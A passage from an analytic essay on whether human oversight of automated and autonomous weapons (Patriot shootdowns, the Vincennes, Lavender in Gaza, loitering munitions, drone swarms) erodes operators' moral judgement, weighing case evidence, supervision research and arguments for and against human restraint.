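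The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force inquiry's finding that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also found that the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's query, had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery could also have queried aircraft with a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

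The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, argues that clearing a crew because it followed procedure helps set a standard for how much human control is acceptable. Punishing the lieutenant would not have repaired the transponder, but Huelss's concern is fair when applied to the army.

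Authorisation is the only one of Kelman's three processes visible here, since the crew's superiors had taught them to defer to the machine. Dehumanisation hardly applies to people who think they are shooting at a missile. The simpler explanation is that the crew lacked information. The British board thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have led the crew to identify the Tornado as friendly. If so, the crew had sound enough judgement but no opportunity to use it.

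Even an alert crew could be too slow. About 12 hours earlier, a Patriot battery had automatically fired at a nonexistent target before its crew could override the system, according to logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004).

### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give people a chance to recheck targets before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

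On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre also identified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official finding that these matching reports made both batteries and the command centre increasingly confident that the threat was real. Two Patriot missiles then destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

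According to the official summary, as The Washington Post reported it, the command centre ordered the launch. But in Hawley's account, the tactical director there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

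The cause of the false missile is also uncertain. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can produce a "ghost" missile. If something like this happened, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because the same fault may have affected both batteries.

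An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command, which ran the war, decided against any discipline. The director did not mean to fire, so it is hard to see moral disengagement here. Commanders had added a human decision to an automatic weapon, but the person making it did not understand what it would do. Better training or a clearer control panel might have saved the pilot.

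### When almost everything in the sky is friendly

The two aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the invasion, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. The rates below are illustrative and assume that the system detects all nine missiles.

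| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles | Share of all "missiles" that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 41 | 82% |

If friendly flights far outnumber missiles, a system that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights could still be wrong most of the times it shows a missile. A crew trained to trust the symbol would trust it during a missile warning, when it is least reliable.

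But automation did protect people. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board still recommended more operator control. After the shootdowns, new rules required crews to get the Air Force's permission before firing. According to Bode and Watts, who draw on Hawley, this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first.

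Hawley's work on the shootdowns began when a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". These crews had a routine, but it consisted mostly of watching nothing happen, so it was not the kind Kelman described.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airport. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the cruiser fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

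The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues hold that the crew rejected a correct identification, but Bode and Watts report that the Pentagon's inquiry found Aegis could not determine aircraft types, so people had to judge the type themselves. The crew seem to have misread the system rather than overruled it, so the *Vincennes* is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion.

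The design of Aegis made its data easy to misread. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued so hard for a climb or descent indicator in the 1970s that he screamed at his boss. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and apparently reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number might have seen an aircraft that was in fact descending.

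Official investigators put more weight on stress and on "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit evidence to an attack one already expects. *Machine Failing* reports that later researchers thought too much information and awkward displays were better explanations. These causes could easily have combined, since an operator who has to do arithmetic under fire may settle for the answer they expect.

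Permissive rules also played a part. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors after the ship's captain held fire. The United States then gave commanders in the area more freedom to shoot first. The new rules were a kind of authorisation, but the captain of the *Vincennes* believed that he was defending his ship, and Kelman excluded self-defence from the killings he wanted to explain. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data and decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. People could evidently interpret that data correctly, at least when they weren't under the pressure of a gunfight.

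Aegis crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the ship's commander had little awareness of the situation, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025).

### Bode and Watts on "meaningless" control

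Bode and Watts argue that these accidents belong to a pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied the Patriot shootdowns along with three airliner disasters, in Iran in 1988 and 2020 and Ukraine in 2014. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for crews to deliberate, and control has come to mean less as each upgrade has taken over more of the work. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

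They also think that governments have come to accept this reduced role without openly agreeing to it. A 1987 American law, for example, forbids missile-defence systems to use lethal force without "an affirmative human decision". Hawley remarked that armed forces could meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. If that becomes the normal meaning of human control, a treaty that requires it may change very little.

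In 2020 an Iranian crew who had been warned of incoming cruise missiles shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

The second sense is harder to establish. Bode and Watts document how the machines and the crews' tasks changed, but they have no measure of how well earlier crews judged. They also chose cases in which the weapon hit the wrong aircraft. Crews who recognise a false alarm and hold fire rarely prompt an inquiry, so the cases cannot show how often oversight works. It is also unclear whether the weapons in Iran and Ukraine were in automatic mode, so it is hard to know how much automation contributed.

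The finding most relevant to the argument about decay is that the US Army cut its Patriot crews' training because it trusted the system, and the crews became less competent as a result. But they lost technical knowledge, such as when the Patriot was likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and the army could reverse the decision that caused the loss.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Kelman's theory should fit officers who review lists of suspected militants better than it fits air-defence operators, because the officers know that each entry is a person, while the operators usually believe that the target is a missile or a warplane.

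In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Israel's war in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a decision-support system that used machine learning to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Another decision-support system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

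According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% were correct. The army then gave blanket approval to use the lists. Officers no longer had to examine why the machine had chosen someone, and Abraham's sources said they were to treat its output much like an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

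If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The officers said that Lavender sometimes picked out police officers, relatives of militants, or people who had the same name as a militant. Checking the target's sex would catch almost none of these errors. The error rate also depended on what the army counted as a militant, and one officer said that the number of targets changed with how strict that definition was.

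The officers also described rules that would have led to many deaths even if every name had been right. The army often attacked the men at home, because they were easier to find there, and it allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

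Later reporting contradicts parts of the denial. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but lowered this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained personnel attacked people without any confirmation. The Post's reporting supports the account of weaker checks, but it also suggests that the rules still required more than a quick check of the target's sex. The New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack that started the war, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its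 rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

### Policy or loss of judgement

In the officers' account, authorisation clearly came from command. Commanders approved the lists in advance, so the officers could follow them without being impressed by the machine. Working through dozens of targets a day also resembles routinisation, and a limit of 15 or 20 civilians reduces families to a number.

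But the same facts fit a simpler explanation, that commanders wanted many targets quickly and wrote the rules accordingly. If the army had asked for 20 minutes per target and officers had gradually cut that to 20 seconds over a year, that would be strong evidence of decay. Here the officers described a short check that commanders permitted within weeks. The size of the list didn't make such a short check unavoidable. At 20 minutes each, 100 officers working eight hours a day could have reviewed 37,000 names in about 15 days, although the army may not have had that many qualified officers available.

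Anger is another explanation. One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This testimony is about as close as any to what Renic and Schwarz fear, since the officer seems to say that the software made killing less difficult. But he also thought it made the decisions less vengeful.

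Six people a journalist chose to quote cannot show how common any of this was. Thousands of others worked in Israeli intelligence, and some may have spent an hour on each name. The selection could also hide damage to people's judgement, because officers who no longer saw anything wrong would have had little reason to talk to a reporter. The six could still describe what troubled them, which suggests that their moral judgement had survived the work, even if they had not acted on it at the time.

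### American strikes on Iran in 2026

Much less is known about human review in the American campaign against Iran, which began alongside Israel's on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported in March that planners were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that included Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the newspaper, the system proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

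Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that month that American forces were using AI to sift through data. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The 20-second check in Gaza also had a person in the loop. Cooper did not say how long reviewers spent on a target, what they looked at or how many proposals they turned down. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but planners may have examined many of them weeks earlier, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long reviewers spent on each one.

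On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible. Planners had apparently relied on old intelligence that still showed the school building as part of the base. Officials told the newspaper that human error was more likely than AI to be the cause.

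Outdated data would explain the strike even if the reviewers had lost none of their moral judgement. A careful reviewer who checked the proposed coordinates against the same old records would have found a match. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a recent image of the building and enough time to look at it. Permissive rules may have mattered too, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised a campaign without "stupid rules of engagement". To tell these explanations apart from routinisation, investigators would need to know whether the reviewers had newer images and, if so, whether anyone opened them.

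## Whether the argument extends to handlers of autonomous weapons

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who choose or approve targets one at a time, so it may not apply to handlers of autonomous weapons. A handler who sends a weapon to search a valley has no names to review, unlike the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

Renic and Schwarz and Güneysu do not set out their case as a list of premises, but together it runs roughly as follows:

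1. Authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation weaken the restraint of people who kill within an organised system.
2. Autonomous weapons create the conditions for all three processes.
3. Handlers work under those conditions.
4. Handlers therefore lose the capacity to oversee.

The first premise is Kelman's. Renic and Schwarz defend the second by arguing that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic. Güneysu adds that soldiers who stop using their moral judgement eventually lose it. Without this addition the conclusion doesn't follow, because Kelman's processes might only suspend a person's judgement until the end of a shift.

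The third premise has the least support. Güneysu's two case studies are signature strikes, in which pilots flew the drones, and the use of targeting software in Gaza. Renic and Schwarz think the effect on agency is "particularly pronounced" when operators must act on incoming information within seconds, as people who approve or veto attacks do. Güneysu predicts that personnel will become "happy automatons" who follow AI-generated decisions, but an autonomous weapon carries out the attack itself, so it gives its handler no decisions to follow.

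### From approving targets to activating weapons

A handler makes the main decision before the weapon has found a target. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises an earlier UN text under which states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. A handler applies such limits to a particular mission. In September 2026 Turkey's delegation said it understood the new text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

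Setting those parameters takes human moral judgement because the weapon has none. The philosopher Seumas Miller points out that software can only follow measurable stand-ins for a moral rule. His example is an instruction to shoot only at "weapons-carrying bipeds" in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds (Miller, 2025). Whoever writes or selects such a description must consider everyone who might fit it, such as a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back.

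The handler also has to judge how long the description will stay safe to use. Suppose an ambulance crosses the search area once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance of at least one crossing during a mission of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of crossings per hour.

| Length of mission | Chance that an ambulance enters the area |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
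| 6 hours | 45% |
| 24 hours | 91% |

The weapon might recognise the ambulance and not attack it. But a handler who extends the mission from one hour to six makes it far more likely that an ambulance will cross the area and that the weapon will have to recognise it. Halving the area would reduce the chance of a crossing within six hours to about 26%, if ambulances are equally likely to cross either half.

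Miller argues that some loss of control over a weapon can be morally acceptable, depending on factors such as the weapon's firepower and reach, the quality of its sensor data, how close civilians are and how unpredictable the software is. A small drone that flies a few kilometres over trenches that civilians left long ago is one of the easier cases to justify. A handler who can tell that case from a harder one is exercising the judgement that Renic and Schwarz fear will be lost.

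### Fewer decisions or repeated launches

Making fewer decisions might preserve a handler's judgement. Kelman thought routine was dangerous because it left people no occasion to ask a moral question, and a launch is an obvious occasion to ask one. The handler may have an hour to prepare, with no other targets waiting.

Handlers may also take a launch more seriously if they see it as the decision to kill. According to Renic and Schwarz, the philosopher Deane Baker defends this view, arguing that autonomous weapons carry out the intentions of whoever decides to use them. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar, replies that when a machine makes all the critical decisions, people have delegated the legal and ethical judgements to it. A handler who agrees with Chengeta may feel that launching the weapon leaves those judgements to someone or something else.

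But launches can become routine too. A handler might study maps of the valley for an hour on the first night, and on the fortieth night just load the previous night's settings and change the date. This will feel reasonable if nothing bad seems to have happened on the first 39 nights, but a handler whose weapons lose their link may not know what happened.

A handler who launches three weapons a shift for 200 shifts a year makes 600 launches. An operator who reviews one proposal a minute makes as many decisions in ten hours. If decisions become routine mainly through repetition, the handler's should do so much more slowly. However, each careless launch could do more harm, because one set of parameters may govern several attacks.

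There is also a tension within the composite argument, because its two problems depend on the number of decisions in opposite ways. Kelman's routinisation gets worse with repetition, while Vallor's moral deskilling, which Güneysu adopts, gets worse with lack of practice. Frequent launches therefore make routinisation more likely but should, in principle, give the handler practice. Both problems can still arise together if the handler keeps repeating a task that does not exercise judgement, such as reloading old settings. The composite argument is therefore most convincing for busy units that work from templates.

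### How each process changes for a handler

Authorisation by command probably becomes stronger with autonomous weapons. Before an American handler activates one, senior officials have normally approved the weapon twice and a commander has authorised the mission, so the handler's own contribution may seem small. Milgram's participants also obeyed more readily when someone else delivered the shocks. Renic and Schwarz expect that personnel will become involved in an action "without really making a decision", in Kelman's words, because a commander has decided to deploy the weapon and the machine seems superior.

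Handlers' deference to the machine differs from operators' more in kind than in degree. The experiments on automation bias measured how often people gave up their own answer when a machine disagreed with it. A handler gives no answer about individual targets, and instead has to trust the weapon in advance, for hours and in conditions nobody has seen yet. That trust may last longer than an operator's, because a handler with no video sees fewer of the machine's mistakes.

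Routinisation weakens in the stream of small approvals, where Kelman's theory fits best, and shifts to preparing missions and watching screens. It may also affect the people who review attacks afterwards. Güneysu expects superiors to find it both very difficult and "clearly redundant" to audit the numbers that autonomous weapons report. If so, the handler would hear less about past mistakes.

Dehumanisation changes the most when the argument is extended to handlers. An operator can stop seeing the person on the screen as a person, but a handler may have only a category and can forget what sort of people it contains. "Armed men" might include shepherds, police officers and wedding guests firing into the air in celebration. Having only a category could make indifference easier than it was for drone crews, who watched particular families for days. The danger is much smaller when the category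 is "air-defence radars".

### Losing a capacity and having no use for one

Much of what Renic and Schwarz say about handlers would be true of anyone in that role. They write that qualities such as judgement and moral restraint "have little space to operate" within systematic killing, and that a person on the loop has little or no ability to override what the system does. Güneysu goes further, saying that the human contribution to the decision "does converge to zero" with autonomous weapons. If that is true, even a handler with excellent judgement could be unable to use it.

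One way to separate the two problems is to imagine replacing a tired handler with a fresh, conscientious one. If the weapon has already lost its link, neither handler can stop it, so the weakness lies in the role. If the replacement looks at the saved settings and refuses to launch because refugees have started using the road, the problem was the first handler's judgement, which may have decayed or never developed.

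The third premise therefore holds for only part of the job. A handler's eroded judgement can affect an attack before activation, and during monitoring if the link works and the handler has time to intervene. For the rest of the mission, the better-supported conclusion is that the role doesn't use the handler's judgement at all. Over many years, this could produce handlers who have never learned to judge an individual attack, as Vallor fears, even if nobody loses a skill they once had.

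The balance between these problems varies greatly between weapons, as four cases show. The cases use the characterisation of September 2026, which is still not law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the Review Conference in November failed to launch treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

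### A munition that hunts radars

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is one of the oldest loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. It detects radar signals and dives into the source of one that matches an air-defence radar. Several countries, including China and India, have bought it.

If a handler sends the weapon to attack any radar of certain types in an area, the weapon chooses among them, so it falls within the characterisation. If personnel have already located a particular radar and send the weapon against it, the exception for specific targets seems to apply, although the handler's work is almost the same in both cases.

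The composite argument is fairly weak for anti-radar weapons such as the Harpy. A radar is far more likely to be military than a person with a rifle is to be a fighter, and nobody needs to dehumanise a radar crew to attack its equipment in wartime. A pilot who fires an ordinary anti-radar missile doesn't see the crew either. The serious mistakes are likely to be technical, such as using a signal library that confuses a civilian radar with a military one, or failing to check what is next to the antenna. A handler with sound moral judgement could make either mistake. The later Harop, from the same manufacturer, adds a camera and a data link so that an operator can look at the target and call off the attack.

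### A drone that loses its link

Miller notes that Ukraine's armed forces have come to rely heavily on semi-autonomous drones, partly because they are short of soldiers. With many of these drones, the pilot selects a target on the video and software steers the drone through the last part of the attack, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

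After its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones had lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI and exploded at the targets the service had designated.

When a pilot has picked out a particular tank or bomber, the exception applies and the weapon does not count as autonomous, even though nobody can stop it in the last seconds. The weapon does count as autonomous if the drone responds to a lost link by searching for any tank in the area. A setting chosen before take-off could therefore change the pilot from an operator to a handler during the flight.

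The exception can also cover long searches. Miller points out that manufacturers could equip drones like the American Predator and Reaper with facial recognition to find a person on their own. If commanders had named one man as the target, a drone that searched for him unsupervised for a day would still seem to fall outside the characterisation.

Kelman's concept of routinisation fits this case best when the weapon is not legally autonomous. A pilot who selects six vehicles a day as targets repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, as other drone crews do. A handler who launches a drone to search for targets makes fewer such decisions but gives up more control with each one.

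The best-known report of a drone searching without a link to its operator comes from Libya. Citing a UN report, Miller describes a Turkish-made Kargu-2 that tracked and attacked soldiers there in 2020 without human intervention. The UN experts were more cautious. They wrote that the drones' programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", but did not clearly establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself or that anyone had died as a result.

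### A sentry gun at a border

The South Korean company DoDAAM makes a gun turret called the Super aEgis II, which can detect and track people at long range. The company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the turret might make a mistake. An operator now had to enter a password and then give the order to shoot.

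On the chair's reading, the characterisation depends on what a system can do. If the gun's software still contains the automatic mode behind a password, the gun arguably counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even when a soldier approves every shot. If the manufacturer has removed the mode, the gun doesn't count as one, and the soldier is an ordinary operator. Inspectors might find it hard to tell the two guns apart from the outside.

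Suppose an army places such a gun at a border in automatic mode, set to shoot anyone who enters a closed strip of land. A soldier who starts a shift takes over a gun that is already on. An officer may have activated it months ago, and authorisation mostly continues by default because nobody has to decide to keep the gun on. The soldier is also likely to spend the shift watching nothing happen, which makes it easy to miss someone who does enter the strip.

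Someone who crosses a guarded border may not be an attacker. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier defected by running across the border at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him. An autonomous gun programmed to fire at everyone coming from the north would have fired at him too. A human guard might have recognised that he was fleeing, although a frightened guard might also have fired.

Of the four cases, the composite argument applies most strongly to the handler in this one, because the targets are people, the target category is crude and the job is monotonous. But the soldier has lost nothing if the job never required a decision. The officer who switched the gun on did have to make a decision, and it may have been a good one for a month when the army expected an invasion.

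### One person supervising a swarm

In 2021, General John Murray of the US Army asked an audience at a military academy whether a human could pick out which robots in a swarm to engage and then make 100 separate decisions. He then asked whether it was even necessary to have a human in the loop, a question Renic and Schwarz quote. Murray was talking about shooting at robots. If the targets were people, a human's inability to make 100 decisions might be a reason not to attack.

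Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers set a target area and the drones coordinated when to strike. The unit needed three people for such a mission instead of nine, which is still about one person per drone. Swarmer was testing larger groups.

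The characterisation covers a swarm that chooses targets within an area, but may not cover one that attacks a single trench or convoy that soldiers have identified. In the shifting networks that Sari describes on EJIL: Talk!, a supervisor may not know which drone's camera supplied the evidence for an attack, or whether that camera had a clear view.

The supervisor gives no approvals here, so they can't become routine, but the supervisor still has to notice when one drone in twenty is about to do something wrong. This is mainly a problem of attention, and unlike the other cases, there is substantial research on it.

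### Research on supervising many machines

Engineers call the number of robots one person can manage the *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003) estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The fan-out is then

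*NT* ÷ *IT* + 1.

If a drone can search for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten drones, a fan-out of ten (9 ÷ 1 + 1). But the result depends on what counts as acceptable performance. The drone may find vehicles well for nine minutes, while the supervisor's knowledge of who is in the street goes out of date after three. If checking the street properly also takes three minutes, the fan-out is only two (3 ÷ 3 + 1). An armed force that calculated fan-out from the drones' hit rate could give a supervisor five times as many drones as one person could responsibly oversee.

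Heath Ruff and colleagues (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones during a search for targets. The participants either controlled the drones manually, approved each action before the system took it, or let the system act unless they objected. Some had an aid that was wrong 5% of the time. Performance was clearly better when the system needed approval than in the other two modes. This supports keeping an approval step when one person supervises a few drones, but the experiment was small and did not test swarms.

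Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel who redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Performance also tended to suffer when people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) studied much larger groups in a US military research programme, in which one commander directed more than 100 flying and driving robots through exercises in a mock town. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, repeatedly passed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. This is consistent with the missile study, despite the much higher number, because the commander instructed groups of robots and did not have to redirect each one.

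All of these studies concern the opportunity to oversee more than the capacity to do it. They show when a person has too much to do, and people who fail with 16 missiles presumably do better again with eight. None followed supervisors for months or examined whether the system should carry out an attack, only whether it could. The studies make it likely that someone in charge of a large swarm would miss bad attacks, but they provide no evidence that the work damages that person's moral judgement.

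### What a study of handlers would have to measure

A useful study would test the decision that handlers make. Researchers could ask them to prepare missions, some of which contain a fact that should change the settings, such as a market day or a new clinic near the road. The equivalent of the catch rate would be the share of these flawed missions that handlers narrow, postpone or refuse, and the equivalent of the false-rejection rate would be the share of sound missions that they block or cut back without good reason. Researchers could adapt some of the realistic situations for autonomous weapons use in UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026). Lawyers and experienced officers would have to agree beforehand which missions were flawed, though they would probably disagree about a few.

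Researchers should test monitoring separately. In a simulated attack with a working link, a child could walk into view without the system giving an alert, and the researchers would record whether the handler stopped the attack in time. They would repeat this with the handler overseeing one, four and sixteen weapons. Some trials should allow plenty of time and good video, because a handler who fails only under pressure lacks the opportunity to oversee but may still have the ability.

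To detect erosion, researchers would have to repeat these tests on the same people, ideally with one test after several weeks away from the job. If a handler's scores fell and then recovered during the break, this would suggest that the work had impaired their judgement only temporarily. The comparison should include both operators who still approve every target and recruits who have done neither job, whose scores could show how skilled people are before any practice.

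Such a study would need more than a few handlers. If one handler catches 16 of 20 flawed missions in January and 12 of 20 in December, chance could easily explain the difference. The same average drop among 50 handlers would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers should also ask handlers why they launched each flawed mission. One might say that the commander had approved it, another might say that the weapon would recognise a clinic, and a third might not have thought about the clinic.

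Armed forces may already have mission logs that could show how often handlers reuse old settings, and whether they do so more as the months pass. If a handler adjusted the search area for most launches in the first month and hardly any in the twelfth, while people kept moving in and out of the valley, that would be a sign of routine. Better knowledge of the valley might explain part of the change, though.

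## Whether losing human restraint would make war worse

If handlers lose their judgement, the harm depends on how much that judgement protected people. Some defenders of autonomous weapons think that human judgement protects people very little, and that civilians would be safer if soldiers made fewer decisions in combat.

### The case against the human soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of this view. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, he writes that designers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the person in the doorway raises a weapon. Arkin also wanted to store the laws of war in the robot's memory as constraints that nobody could override without two-key permission.

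The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and keeps anger in check. He challenges this ideal with psychological research. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot about one in five suspects who were surrendering. In a marksmanship test that approximated combat, a quarter of 2,000 American soldiers hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets.

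Heller also discusses the 2015 American attack that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. American forces took an arch on the building as a sign that it was the Taliban base they were looking for, although arches are common in the region. He doubts that training can remove such errors, and cites equally pessimistic American and Canadian military research.

Deane Baker thinks the decision to kill stays with the people who deploy an autonomous weapon. Baker points out that armed forces already accept some weapons that choose among targets, such as the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the 1960s and can seek out any submarine within its range. Baker thinks that if this torpedo is acceptable, there is no reason to object to autonomous weapons merely because their users do not pick each target.

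Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues also think autonomous weapons can "relieve military personnel from the burden of killing" and so spare them moral injury, the lasting distress of having violated one's conscience. But if Baker is right that the person who deploys the weapon has decided to kill, that person still has something to feel guilty about. Heller thinks someone who activates such a powerful weapon might feel a particular burden. Soldiers would escape moral injury most completely if they stopped regarding the deaths as their doing, which is what Renic and Schwarz fear.

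### What soldiers report and whom they misidentify

Arkin relies partly on a US Army mental-health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by needlessly hitting them or damaging their property. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

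The answers are troubling, and troops may have understated their own misconduct even in an anonymous survey. But most of what they admitted to was roughness at checkpoints and in house searches, jobs that a missile or an armed drone would not take over. The survey is better evidence that anger and loyalty weaken restraint than that a machine would kill fewer civilians.

Larry Lewis's 2018 report for CNA, an American research organisation, deals more directly with killing. He found that misidentification led to about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Heller cites a higher estimate, 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and points out that compassion cannot prevent a killing when the soldier believes the victim is an enemy fighter.

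This weakens both the case for human mercy and Arkin's case for removing emotion. Stress makes people more likely to misidentify a target, but a machine without emotions could still mistake a sickle for a rifle. If mistakes kill more civilians than cruelty does, better sensors and intelligence should save more lives than removing emotion from the decision to fire.

Lewis also draws a different conclusion from Heller's. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan had planners study normal civilian life in an area before an operation, which left soldiers fewer decisions to make under fire. The available data suggested that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. The soldiers presumably had the same biases as before, so an armed force can improve its decisions without removing those biases. Lewis does not oppose autonomous weapons, but he suggests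 using them first where civilians are rare, such as underwater, and comparing their rate of mistaken attacks with that of ordinary weapons.

### Killing without anger

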